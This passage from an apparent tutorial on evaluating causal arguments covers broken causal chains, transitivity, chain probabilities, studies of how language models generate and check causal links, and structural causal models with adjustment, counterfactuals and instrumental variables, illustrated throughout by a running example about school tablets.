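| Missing link | Nothing stated or commonly known leads from one event to the next | How would this bring about that? |
| Reversed link | The supposed effect is really the cause | Which comes first? |
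| Scene drift | The middle term means one thing as an effect and another as a cause | Is it the same event in both links? |
| Threshold effect | The middle event happens, but too weakly to trigger the next | Is there enough of it? |
| Causation that does not carry through | Every link holds, but the last event does not depend on the first | Without the first event, would the last have happened anyway? |

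A link can also fail on its own because a confounder produces both its ends, which is a problem for causal graphs.

The engagement link might be reversed, since pupils who understand a lesson find it easier to pay attention. If causation runs only in that direction, a device that raises attention will not raise learning. Often attention and understanding build on each other from one lesson to the next, in which case the device would have some effect.

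### Drift and thresholds

Chains are especially likely to break when a program assembles them from different texts. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which being tired at work makes someone want to relax, relaxing leads to playing games, playing games leads to a dispute, and the dispute leads to a red card. A sentence supports each link, but the dispute over a game is between Jack and Mike, and the dispute that leads to a red card is between a footballer and a referee. The program joined the two sentences because both contain the word "dispute".

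Their example of a threshold effect is the argument that swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, which causes dehydration. A swimmer swallows tens of millilitres, but dehydration takes hundreds. Both links have the same middle event, swallowing salt water, so a reader who checks only the words will not notice that the amounts differ.

Drift can also go unnoticed in the population the links describe. Suppose tablets hold the attention only of pupils who would pass anyway, while extra attention would change the result only for pupils near the pass mark. Each link is then true of some pupils, but they are different pupils, so the tablets change nobody's result.

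It can be hard to tell which failure a chain has. One of the Chinese chains in the study runs from falling sales to fiercer competition, then to the development of Shenzhen, faster urbanisation and poor water quality. The annotators placed the break at the second link and called it a threshold effect. But in the source sentences, "competition" refers first to one market and then to telecommunications, which looks at least as much like drift.

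Xiong and colleagues built a test from 2,911 five-event chains in a Chinese graph of news events and 1,400 in CauseNet, the English web collection. Three annotators examined each chain, marked the first link where it breaks, and named the problem. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78 for Chinese and 0.76 for English.

The researchers then trained a program, also called ReCo, to decide whether a sound chain stays sound when it gains another link. A link holds only under certain unstated conditions, such as the setting and the amounts involved. ReCo learns to represent these conditions as a list of numbers, using the links' source sentences. It then moves along the chain, comparing the conditions of neighbouring links, and a large mismatch counts against the chain. For instance, it rejected a chain from skin oil to acne to bacteria to salmonellosis and correctly identified drift as the reason,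 since the bacteria in acne are not the ones that cause food poisoning.

Xiong and colleagues' program, ReCo, classified 71.8% of the English test chains correctly and 66.0% of the Chinese ones, about two points better than BERT, an ordinary language model trained on the same task. A program that accepted every English chain would score 65.7%, because the published precision and recall imply that 324 of the 493 were sound. They also imply that ReCo caught only 69 of the 169 broken English chains (41%) and 133 of the 399 broken Chinese ones (33%). Most of the methods in the comparison got worse as chains got longer.

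### When every link holds and the chain still fails

*Causal reasoning with forces* notes that people who are told that sanding causes dust and dust causes sneezing easily conclude that sanding causes sneezing. This inference assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that whenever A causes B and B causes C, A causes C. The philosopher David Lewis made causation transitive by definition in his 1973 theory, in which one event causes another if a chain leads from the first to the second and each event in the chain would not have happened without the one before.

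Ned Hall, another philosopher, invented the best-known counterexample. A boulder rolls towards a hiker. The hiker sees it and ducks, and the boulder passes over him. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it sounds absurd to say that the boulder caused him to survive.

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, wrote the story as equations. Let *F* be 1 if the boulder falls, *D* be 1 if the hiker ducks and *S* be 1 if he survives, and let each be 0 otherwise. The hiker ducks exactly when the boulder falls, and he survives if either no boulder falls or he ducks:

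$$D = F \qquad\qquad S = \max(1 - F,\; D)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $S = \max(1 - F, F)$, which is 1 whether or not the boulder falls. Ducking depends on the boulder, and survival depends on ducking if the boulder falls. But survival does not depend on the boulder, because its fall causes both the danger and the ducking that avoids it.

Every link in a causal chain can be real even if the first event makes no difference to the final outcome. Suppose tablets distract pupils, teachers respond with evening revision classes, and the classes bring the pass rate back to where it was. The tablets led to the classes, and the classes helped pupils pass, so an advocate of tablets could publish the chain with evidence for every step. Yet taking the tablets away would leave the pass rate unchanged.

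Other counterexamples look more like the double meaning of "engaged". In one from Douglas Ehring, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. The salts did not cause the ignition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) summarises L. A. Paul's reply that the salts affected the flame's colour, whereas the ignition came from the flame touching the material. The two links do not share a middle event, so the case does not refute transitivity. Paul says much the same about a case in which a dog bites a right-handed terrorist, who therefore presses the detonator with his left hand. The bite affects which hand he uses, but the bomb would explode whichever hand pressed the detonator.

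That reply doesn't work for the boulder, where the hiker's duck is the same event in both links. Lewis therefore accepted that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. On his view, people resist this because they confuse the general tendency of boulders to kill hikers with what happened in this case.

Lewis had a reason to keep transitivity, since it let him explain cases with a backup cause. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots someone while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee clearly caused the death, but the victim would have died without his shot. Lewis could trace a chain from the shot to the bullet in flight to the death. Hitchcock reaches the same verdict without transitivity, by asking what would have happened if the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had still held back. Halpern and Pearl also reject transitivity in *Causes and Explanations*,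 and most current theories do without it, according to Beckers and Vennekens in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*.

Whether a chain of true causal links supports a conclusion depends on what the conclusion is for. Hall proposed that people have two concepts of causation, production and dependence, and that only production is transitive. Asking who killed a victim is a question about production, but a ministry that wants to know whether tablets will raise pass rates is asking about dependence, so a chain of true links doesn't settle its question. It has to ask whether the pass rate would differ without the tablets. When the last event in a simple chain does depend on the first, even philosophers who deny transitivity in general accept that the first caused the last, according to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013).

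A long causal chain can still seem too weak to justify blaming the person who started it. The same paper describes a legal example in which a match lit aboard a ship ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, its insurers lose a fortune, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The law does not hold the person who lit the match responsible for the suicide. Some philosophers conclude that causation comes in degrees and weakens along a chain.

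### The arithmetic of chains

If a reader is 90% confident in each of five links, and the links are independent, the probability that all five hold is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

To be 90% confident in the whole chain, the reader would need to be about 98% confident in each link. An argument can therefore feel convincing at every step and still be only slightly more likely to be true than false.

Links are independent if learning whether one holds would not change the reader's confidence in the others. Often it would, because if all five links come from the same report, for example, a serious flaw in the report could undermine them all. At one extreme, the links all hold or all fail together, and the chain has the same 90% probability as each link. At the other extreme, no two links ever fail together, so the chance that one of them fails is 5 × 10% = 50%, which leaves 50% for the chain. Five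 links at 90% therefore put the chain somewhere between 50% and 90%, and the figure of 59% assumes independence. The two meanings of "engaged" move the probability towards 50%, since whichever meaning supports one link undermines the other.

The conclusion's probability is also not 59%. Tablets might raise pass rates by a route that the chain leaves out, and a conclusion can be false even when every link is true, as in the hiker example.

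Confidence in a link is also different from the size of its effect. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that tablets add about five minutes of attentive work a day, and 95% sure that each extra minute raises the pass rate by about 0.1 points. The reader can be about 90% sure of the chain, but the predicted effect is only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, compared with the 18-point gap the argument began with. Multiplying effects like this works only if every extra minute raises the pass rate by the same amount. If there is a threshold effect and the pass rate doesn't change until pupils gain twenty minutes, five minutes will not raise it.

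### How far to divide a link

One objection to this method is that a critic can always add another link. The critic can insert the pupil's interest between "uses a tablet" and "is attentive", then something in the brain between interest and attention, and so on. Mechanisms do have parts that themselves have parts, as *Causal reasoning without mechanism* points out, and people know less about them than they think. Even experienced cyclists can't reliably draw how a bicycle works. If every link needed a full mechanism, no causal claim would have support.

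Dividing a link into smaller ones does not create new doubt, even though each new link multiplies in another number below 1. If a reader is 90% confident that the brake lever stops the bicycle, and then learns that a cable connects the lever to the brake, the two new links together should still get roughly 90%. A reader who gives each of them 90%, and so arrives at 81%, has assigned the numbers wrongly.

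A link needs dividing only when the division could change the verdict. It could when the term in the middle is ambiguous, when someone disputes how the effect comes about, or when the evidence covers only part of the step. Good evidence for the link as a whole makes division unnecessary. If a ministry assigns tablets to schools by lot and the schools with tablets do better in repeated trials, its claim has support even if nobody can explain how the tablets help. Similarly, doctors gave people aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

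### Asking models for the missing links

Language models can produce intermediate steps between any cause and effect in seconds. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) tested how trustworthy those steps are. They took 276 cause-effect pairs that argumentation researchers had extracted from online discussions between climate change believers and sceptics (95 from Reddit and 181 from X) and asked nine models to write out all possible chains from each cause to its effect. Newer models have since overtaken all nine, which included three reasoning models, among them OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, and six that answered directly, among them GPT-4o.

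The paper reports 16,230 chains with 83,688 links. Its figures for the individual models add up to 17,095 chains and 87,355 links, and the difference equals o1's output for the Reddit pairs. The number of chains per pair varied widely by model. For the pairs from X, Mistral Nemo averaged about four and Llama 3.1 Nemotron about twenty. Most models averaged four or five links per chain, but one chain from Phi 4-mini had 523.

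The researchers next asked each model about the links in its own chains, one at a time, with a yes-or-no question about whether the stated cause produces the stated effect. The models mostly answered yes. When the researchers swapped cause and effect, the models still answered yes about half the time.

Some of those answers may be right. Melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more heat and melt more ice, so climate links can run both ways. In another example, from Allein and colleagues, air pollution harms trees, and the loss of trees leads to soil erosion and so to water pollution. Shortened to "pollution harms trees" and "harm to trees causes pollution", these links look like a loop, but they aren't one because "pollution" means something different in each. A model given each link without its context can't detect the difference.

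Another test changed only the grammar of the question. "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?" mean the same thing, so a model should answer both alike. On two measures of disagreement that run from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.09 and 0.24 for links in their original direction and between 0.25 and 0.51 for reversed links. The researchers conclude that the models rely partly on shortcuts, including the position of the words. The result also weakens the feedback-loop defence, since answers based on a link that runs both ways should not change with the grammar.

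To judge whole chains, the researchers counted a chain as intact only if a model accepted every link and rejected every reversed link. This test is harsh enough that a sound four-link chain would pass only one time in sixteen with a model that wrongly accepts half of all reversed links, if its errors were independent. A chain containing a real feedback loop should fail even when every link is true.

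### What people made of the chains

The researchers also asked ten master's and doctoral students in communication to judge 36 of o1's chains, with four students judging each. The set included two chains for each of 18 cause-effect pairs, one that the models tended to classify as intact and one that they tended to classify as broken. By majority vote, the students judged 27 of the 36 chains intact and 24 logically coherent.

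Students and models disagreed on half of the chains, as would be expected by chance. The models had accepted half of the sample and the students three quarters, so unrelated verdicts would match on 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 50% of the chains.

The students did not agree much with each other either. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.084 for whether a chain was intact and 0.035 for whether it was coherent. If 70% of all votes were "intact", two students would agree on 58% of chains by chance, and a kappa of 0.084 would mean that they agreed on about 62%.

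With agreement this low, the majority vote is a poor answer key. Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate how reliability grows with the number of judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it gives the combined vote of four such judges a reliability of

$$\frac{4 \times 0.084}{1 + 3 \times 0.084} \approx 0.27$$

and it would take about 44 judges to reach 0.8. Even that assumes there is one right answer, which each student sees through some noise. If some students were asking whether the chain could happen and others whether it usually does, more votes would only reveal which question is more popular. Allein and colleagues write that the human evaluation confirmed the coherence of the chains, which is more than these numbers can bear. For the same reason, nobody can use the students' verdicts to show that the models were wrong.

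People can agree about chains under better conditions. Xiong and colleagues' annotators reached agreement scores of 0.78 and 0.76 when they had to find the first broken link and choose between two named problems. Their task was also easier, because a program had joined unrelated sentences and some of the breaks were obvious, while o1 writes chains that read smoothly. Still, a more specific question probably helps. Anyone building an answer key would do well to ask about single links, specify how strong a link must be, and keep the individual votes to show which links are contested.

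### Auditing a chain automatically

In *Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model builds causal chains and checks them before it answers. The system handles only questions of the form "If X happens, does Y become more or less likely?" and receives no text to consult.

The search starts at X and prompts the model for up to three direct effects, each labeled "increases" or "decreases". It keeps the two that seem most likely to lead to Y, prompts for their effects, and continues for up to four rounds. If the search ends near Y without reaching it, the model judges whether a final link to Y is plausible.

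Each path from X to Y then goes through two checks. The premise check discards any path with a step that contradicts the question. If the question is what happens when every pupil gets a tablet, a path through "pupils share one tablet per class" has to go. The other check probes each link with a counterfactual, asking whether removing or reversing the cause would change the effect, and yields a score between 0 and 1. (The published prompt asks only for true or false, so it is unclear where intermediate scores come from.) The score for a path *p* is the product

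$$S(p) = V_{\text{premise}}(p) \times \prod_{\text{links } e \text{ in } p} V(e)$$

where $V_{\text{premise}}$ is 1 if the path passes the premise check and 0 if it does not. The system drops paths that score below 0.6. It then works out whether each remaining path raises or lowers Y, adds up the scores on each side and goes with the heavier one. If the evidence is weak or conflicting, the model sees the paths and has the final say.

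Because the system multiplies the confidences of the links, it favours arguments that skip steps. It discards a chain of five links at 0.9 each, whose product is 0.59, but keeps a single vague link from X to Y at 0.7. It also weighs paths by confidence alone, so a certain but trivial effect can outweigh a large and fairly likely one.

Lan and colleagues tested the system with three small models on 200 medical questions, 212 science questions from the WIQA collection and 100 questions made from CauseNet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The middle column shows the best of three methods that have the model reason in free text first.

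| Questions | Model | Direct answer | Best free-text method | Causal-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 59.5 | 67.0 |
| | Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 46.0 | 74.5 |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 42.5 | 60.5 | 81.5 |
| WIQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 51.4 | 67.9 |
| | Mistral 7B | 31.1 | 41.5 | 65.1 |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 44.3 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| CauseNet | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 |
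| | Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 66.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 |

Causal-Audit scores highest in every row, but the margins need careful interpretation. With two possible answers, guessing scores about 50%, and several of the direct-answer scores are well below that. Mistral's 31.1% on WIQA suggests a systematic error in how it processed the questions. Reversing all its answers would have scored 68.9%, higher than Causal-Audit's score. The accuracies are also the best of several attempts, and the researchers left out every question whose right answer was "no effect", the answer that matters most for catching unsupported claims.

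The medical answer key is based on whether a symptom and a disease occur together in patient records, so a system can score well by knowing associations. The CauseNet answer key is computed by multiplying the directions along a path of claims. This assumes that causation carries through the whole path, and it favors systems that do the same multiplication. The paper doesn't report results with the link check switched off, so the gains could come entirely from building the graph.

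The same model proposes the links and audits them, so an error that leads it to suggest a false link will probably lead it to approve that link too, just as Allein and colleagues' models endorsed most of what they had written. This happens in a worked example in the paper, which asks whether Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, becomes more or less likely if a patient has noticed no new fatigue or aches. Lan and colleagues' system found three paths, and two of them pointed to "less", so it answered "less", which matches the answer key. But both of those paths rely on false links. In one, a higher probability of infection lowers the probability of Chagas disease. In the other, the absence of symptoms makes the patient's health worse, and better health makes Chagas disease more likely. The links that survived the audit scored between about 0.9 and 1.0.

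## Structural causal models as a test of causal claims

Someone who checks only the links in a causal chain will miss a common cause, because it is not a step in the chain. School wealth, for example, may explain both the tablets and the pass rates without being a step between them. A structural causal model (SCM) can include common causes. It is a causal graph with an equation for each variable, and it determines what an observer would see, what an intervention would do, and how a past case would have turned out under other conditions. A checker can use it to work out whether the evidence in an argument is of a kind that could settle the claim.

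### A model of the tablet argument

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM as four things taken together:

- $V$, the variables that the model explains
- $U$, the background causes that it leaves unexplained
- $F$, a set of functions, one for each variable in $V$, which compute its value from other variables in $V$ and from background causes
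- $P(U)$, the probabilities of the background causes

To model the tablet argument, pick one pupil at random. Let *W* be 1 if the pupil's school is wealthy, *T* be 1 if the school hands out tablets and *S* be 1 if the pupil passes, and let each be 0 otherwise. If wealth can affect both tablets and passing, and tablets can affect passing, the equations are

$$W = f_W(U_W) \qquad T = f_T(W, U_T) \qquad S = f_S(W, T, U_S)$$

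$U_T$ covers everything besides wealth that decides whether a school buys tablets, such as whether the head teacher likes gadgets. $U_S$ covers everything else that decides whether the pupil passes, such as how well the pupil slept. In this model, the background causes are independent of one another. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, heads who like gadgets also tend to hire better teachers.

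The graph has three arrows: W → T, W → S and T → S. Drawing an arrow assumes very little, because the effect along it may be zero. Pearl (2009) writes in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Here, the analyst assumes that good results do not make a school rich (no arrow from *S* to *W*) and that no hidden factor affects both *T* and *S*.

The equations in a structural causal model have a direction, from cause to effect, unlike those in ordinary algebra. In Pearl's example, the severity of a symptom equals a constant times the severity of the disease, plus other factors. Algebra lets us rearrange the equation to solve for the severity of the disease, but that doesn't mean suppressing the symptom would cure the disease.

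Now suppose that half the schools are wealthy, that 80% of wealthy schools and 20% of the others have tablets, and that pupils pass at a rate of 70% in wealthy schools and 40% in the others, with or without tablets. If all schools are the same size, 1,000 pupils divide up like this:

| | Pupils | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy school, tablets | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Wealthy school, no tablets | 100 | 70 | 70% |
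| Other school, tablets | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Other school, no tablets | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| All pupils with tablets | 500 | 320 | 64% |
| All pupils without tablets | 500 | 230 | 46% |

The gap is 18 points, as in the argument, although tablets make no difference to anyone. (The earlier example about school funding reached the same gap with higher pass rates. The argument gives only the gap, so it fits both.)

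### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables in a graph can be associated even when neither affects the other, because association can also run against the arrows. A path is any unbroken series of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path produces an association depends on the variables in the middle.

In a chain, such as tablets → attention → learning, the two ends are associated. If the chain is the only path between them, the association disappears among pupils who pay equal attention.

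A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in T ← W → S. Its ends are associated too, and holding the middle variable fixed removes the association. In the table, pupils with and without tablets have different pass rates overall but the same pass rate within each kind of school.

A collider is the reverse of a fork, with two arrows meeting at the middle variable. The ends of such a path are not associated until someone selects cases by the middle variable. Suppose a magazine profiles every school that has tablets, excellent results or both. Half of all schools have tablets, half have excellent results, and the two are unrelated. Of 100 schools, 25 have both, 25 have only tablets, 25 have only excellent results and 25 have neither, so the magazine profiles 75. Of the 50 profiled schools with tablets, 25 have excellent results. Of the 25 without tablets, all do. Someone who relied on the profiles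 would conclude that tablets harm results, but the association comes only from how the magazine chooses its schools.

Pearl combines these three cases into one rule. A set of variables *Z* blocks a path if either of these holds:

- The path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in *Z*.
- The path contains a collider that is not in *Z* and has no descendant in *Z*, where a descendant is any variable that one can reach by following the arrows forward.

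If *Z* blocks every path between two variables, then *Z* d-separates them (the "d" stands for "directional"), and they are independent among cases with the same values of *Z*. An unblocked path usually produces an association, but it may not if two effects cancel exactly, such as when revision classes offset the distraction from tablets.

### Intervening in the model

To represent the intervention do(T = 1), in which every pupil gets a tablet, replace the equation for *T* with *T* = 1 and leave the other equations alone. On the graph, this means deleting every arrow into *T*. Wealth no longer influences who has tablets, so pupils with tablets are now an even mix from wealthy and other schools, and their pass rate is

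$$P(S{=}1 \mid do(T{=}1)) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55$$

Taking every tablet away gives the same 55%, so the effect of tablets is zero.

An association can even have the opposite sign from the effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug and a disease that a quarter of patients naturally resist. The drug raises survival from 70% to 100% among resistant patients but cuts it from 30% to zero among the rest. Most resistant patients have hypertension, and no other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without it. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive and only 32% of untreated ones. Yet 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would if nobody did.

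### What to hold fixed

An analyst usually has records and a graph, without the equations. The back-door criterion shows when that is enough. For the effect of *X* on *Y*, it asks for a set of variables *Z* that meets two conditions:

1. No variable in *Z* is a descendant of *X*.
2. *Z* blocks every path between *X* and *Y* that has an arrow pointing into *X*.

Paths of the second kind are back-door paths. They can make *X* and *Y* vary together without carrying any effect of *X*. If *Z* meets both conditions, it is an adjustment set, and the adjustment formula gives the effect of the intervention from observational data:

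$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The ordinary conditional probability is almost the same sum:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

In the tablet model, the back-door path is T ← W → S, and conditioning on *W* blocks it. The raw and adjusted pass rates average the same wealth-group pass rates with different weights. In the raw rate of 64%, wealthy schools have a weight of 0.8, their share among schools with tablets. In the adjustment formula, their weight is 0.5, their share among all schools, which gives 55%. The formula works only if each wealth group includes some schools with tablets and some without, because otherwise there is nothing to compare within that group.

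In the drug example, resistance affects both the symptom and survival, and the symptom affects who gets the drug. No one recorded resistance, but the symptom lies on the only back-door path. Adjusting for the symptom turns the misleading 74% and 32% into the correct 25% and 40%. An analyst therefore doesn't have to measure every common cause, as long as the measured variables block every back-door path.

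Adjusting for every recorded variable can remove part of the effect of *X*, because some of those variables may be descendants of *X*. If tablets work by raising attention, comparing equally attentive pupils will show no effect.

Adjusting for variables from before the tablets arrived can also introduce bias. Suppose a district ran a digital skills scheme last year. Heads who like gadgets signed their schools up, and so did heads under pressure from ambitious parents. The heads who like gadgets later bought tablets, and the ambitious parents help their children pass. The scheme is therefore a collider on the path between tablets and passing, and that path carries no association until an analyst compares only schools that joined. For this reason, Pearl warns against the common practice of conditioning on as many earlier measurements as possible.

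### The test itself

An effect is identifiable if the assumed graph and the available kind of data determine it. Pearl's formal definition compares models. A quantity *Q* is identifiable under a set of assumptions if, for any two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ that satisfy them,

$$P_{M_1}(v) = P_{M_2}(v) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(M_1) = Q(M_2)$$

where $P(v)$ is the distribution of the recorded variables. To show that an effect is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that fit the assumptions and the data but disagree about the effect.

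For the tablet argument this is easy, because its author recorded only tablets and passes. In the model above, wealth accounts for the whole gap. In a second model with the same graph, wealth has no effect on passing, and a pupil's chance is 46% without a tablet and 64% with one. Both models produce the 18-point gap, but tablets have no effect in the first and raise the pass rate by 18 points in the second. Recording tablets and passes for more pupils would not show which model is right, because both predict the same data.

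A causal claim is therefore supported, relative to a graph and a set of data, if two things are true. The effect has to be identifiable from that kind of data given the graph, and the estimate has to bear the claim out, in direction and size, by more than chance would easily produce. The tablet claim could come out in several ways:

| Evidence | Identifiable? | Estimated effect | Verdict, relative to the graph |
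|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets and passes | no | none possible | unsupported |
| Tablets, passes and wealth | yes | 0 points | the data count against the claim |
| Tablets and passes, after a lottery among many schools | yes | 5 points, with a small margin of error | supported |

In the first row, tablets may still work. The second row is evidence that they don't, which is a stronger finding and requires more information.

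Failing the back-door test does not prove that an effect is unidentifiable. The criterion is sufficient but not complete, as *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) notes, and Pearl gives cases where no adjustment set exists but a mediator provides another way in. If nobody recorded wealth, but tablets affect passing only through minutes of practice, *m*, then

$$P(s \mid do(t)) = \sum_m P(m \mid do(t))\,P(s \mid do(m))$$

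and an analyst can estimate both factors from ordinary records. The first is just $P(m \mid t)$, and the second comes from adjusting for tablets. This is a rigorous version of arguing by mechanism. It works only if practice is the whole mechanism and wealth affects practice in no way except through tablets. It would fail if wealthy schools, say, got more practice out of the same devices. The 2026 paper relaxes the conditions under which the formula holds, and other researchers have found complete criteria that decide for any such graph whether an effect is identifiable.

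### Amina's case

Amina had no tablet and failed. To say that she would have passed with one is to make a counterfactual claim, and that takes more than a graph. The answer is trivial in the model where tablets do nothing. So take a different one, in which a tablet adds ten points to every pupil's chance:

$$S = 1 \text{ if } U_S < 0.4 + 0.3W + 0.1T$$

where $U_S$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Amina's school is not wealthy. Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps:

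1. Abduction: use what happened to update the background causes. Amina failed without a tablet, so her $U_S$ was at least 0.4.
2. Action: replace the equation for *T* with *T* = 1.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome. With a tablet she passes if $U_S$ is below 0.5. Given that it lies between 0.4 and 1, the probability is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%.

If the ministry gave tablets to all pupils at schools like Amina's, 50% would pass. Her own chance is much lower because her failure is evidence about her.

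Even a perfect trial could not establish the 17%. It would show that 40% of such pupils pass without tablets and 50% pass with them. The results would be the same if, in every hundred pupils, tablets caused all 40 who would have passed without them to fail, and 50 of the other 60 to pass. Then Amina's chance would be 50 in 60, or 83%. The trial results are compatible with anything from 17% to 83%, and narrowing that range requires an assumption about how tablets affect individual pupils.

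*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives a simpler example, in which a player bets a dollar on a coin toss. An experiment would show that guessing heads and guessing tails win equally often. Yet a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost.

Counterfactuals can also show that a treatment that would be harmful if everyone received it was good for those who did. In the invented hospital, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. Giving the drug to everyone would do great harm, but the doctors were choosing the right patients to treat.

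Some statisticians would rather avoid quantities that nobody can observe. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of frameworks, mentions a decision-theoretic approach that does not use counterfactuals. This approach can answer the ministry's question about what a policy would do, but it cannot assess a claim about what would have happened to Amina.

### Research designs as reasons for missing arrows

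Deleting an arrow from a causal diagram is easy, but it assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another. A good research design gives others a reason to accept that assumption.

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which schools get tablets. This replaces the equation for *T* with a random draw, removing the arrow from wealth and every other arrow that pointed into *T*, including those nobody thought of. No adjustment is necessary, although chance can still leave the groups unequal in a small trial. Randomisation doesn't remove arrows from the lottery to variables other than *T*. If the losing schools become demoralised or buy new textbooks to compensate, the comparison will include those effects too.

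In a natural experiment, an accident assigns the treatment instead of a lottery. Suppose a fire at a supplier's warehouse delays tablets by a year for half of the schools that ordered them. If the fire alone determined which schools waited, the causal diagram for these schools that year has no arrow from wealth to tablets. A critic may discover that the supplier served its richest customers first, which would restore the arrow. Both sides can compare the schools' budgets and earlier results to check whether the two groups were similar before the fire.

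Trials rarely go to plan. Some schools that win tablets leave them in a cupboard, and some that lose buy their own. Comparing users with non-users would let wealth back in, because wealthy losers can more easily afford tablets. Comparing winners with losers is still sound, but it measures the effect of winning the lottery. To get from there to the effect of using tablets, an analyst can treat the lottery as an instrumental variable, meaning a variable *Z* that affects *X* and is related to *Y* only through *X*. Two kinds of arrow have to be missing:

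- No arrow runs from *Z* to *Y* except through *X*. Pearl calls this the exclusion restriction.
- No common cause links *Z* to *Y*.

Randomisation justifies the second assumption but not the first, which would fail if winning schools also got a week of teacher training. When the relationships are linear, the effect is

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, X)}$$

If a lottery decides which schools win tablets, the effect of using a tablet is the difference in pass rates between winning and losing schools divided by the difference in tablet use. If 60% of pupils at winning schools and 10% at losing schools use tablets, and the winners' pass rate is two points higher, the effect is 2 / 0.5 = 4 points. This calculation is valid for all pupils only if tablets help them equally. Otherwise, 4 points is the average effect for pupils whose use depended on the lottery, provided that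 winning put nobody off tablets.

Data can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid. Suppose that 70% of pupils at losing schools had no tablet and failed, and that 40% of pupils at winning schools had no tablet and passed. If the lottery affects results only through tablets, each pupil would either fail without a tablet or pass without one, whichever kind of school they attended. A fair lottery makes the two sets of schools alike, so the two percentages cannot add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 110%, so the lottery must also have affected results in some other way. Pearl calls the general rule the instrumental inequality. Many invalid instruments also satisfy it, so passing this test is only weak evidence that an instrument is valid.

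### Where does the graph come from?

The most important objection to the whole method runs as follows:

1. The verdict on a causal claim depends on the graph.
2. The text that makes the claim rarely states a graph.
3. The data rarely settle which graph is right.
4. So whoever applies the test has to supply the graph from their own judgement.
5. People who disagree about the claim can supply different graphs, and each will get the verdict they started with.

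The first premise is true, and the tablet data show how much an estimated effect can depend on the direction of one arrow. Suppose an advocate of tablets looks at the table of 1,000 pupils and draws T → W → S, claiming that schools with tablets attract donors and well-off families, become wealthy and then get better results. This chain fits every number in the table as well as the fork does. But on the advocate's graph wealth is a mediator, so adjusting for it is a mistake, and the effect of tablets is the full 18 points.

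The second premise is also hard to deny. The tablet argument leaves out both wealth and how schools came to buy the devices. Even in the academic papers that Saklad and colleagues collected, some of the variables in the diagrams don't appear in the text. If the arrows are drawn from what other people claim, the result is a claim graph, which may only repeat a popular mistake.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a strong version of the third premise. For any SCM, another one exists that produces the same observational data but gives a different answer to some question about an intervention, so a larger sample does not help tell the two apart. Pearl points out that a causal assumption keeps its influence as data accumulate, whereas the influence of the starting beliefs that Bayesian statisticians assign to numerical quantities tends to fade.

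Data can still rule out some graphs, which is consistent with the word "rarely" in the premise. If wealth is the only connection between tablets and passing, pass rates with and without tablets must match within each wealth group, so a clear gap would refute that claim. Pearl's example is a chain of three variables that rests on seven assumptions, each a missing arrow or a missing common cause. No observational data can test any of the seven alone, but together they imply that the first and last variables are unrelated once the middle one is fixed.

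The fourth and fifth steps more or less follow. The test moves the dispute from the claim to the graph, which helps because the new dispute is usually narrower. The critic and the advocate, who began by disagreeing about whether tablets work, now disagree about whether the schools were wealthy before the tablets arrived, and they can settle that by checking the schools' accounts.

In Pearl's view, every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test, whether or not anyone draws a graph. Someone who moves straight from the 18-point gap to a national tablet policy has assumed that no common cause matters, and a reader who sees only the prose cannot easily tell which assumption to question.

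An explicit assumption can still be false, and a tidy diagram may make it look better supported than it is. Programs that run these tests have the same problem. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* that their checker certifies only correct decisions about effects if the graph and data distribution are right, but they note that omitting a single confounding arrow can reverse a verdict. Sometimes no record can show whether a disputed arrow belongs in the graph. If the suspected common cause was never measured, as with a school's ambition, the claim stays unsupported for anyone who finds that suspicion reasonable.

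### Partial answers

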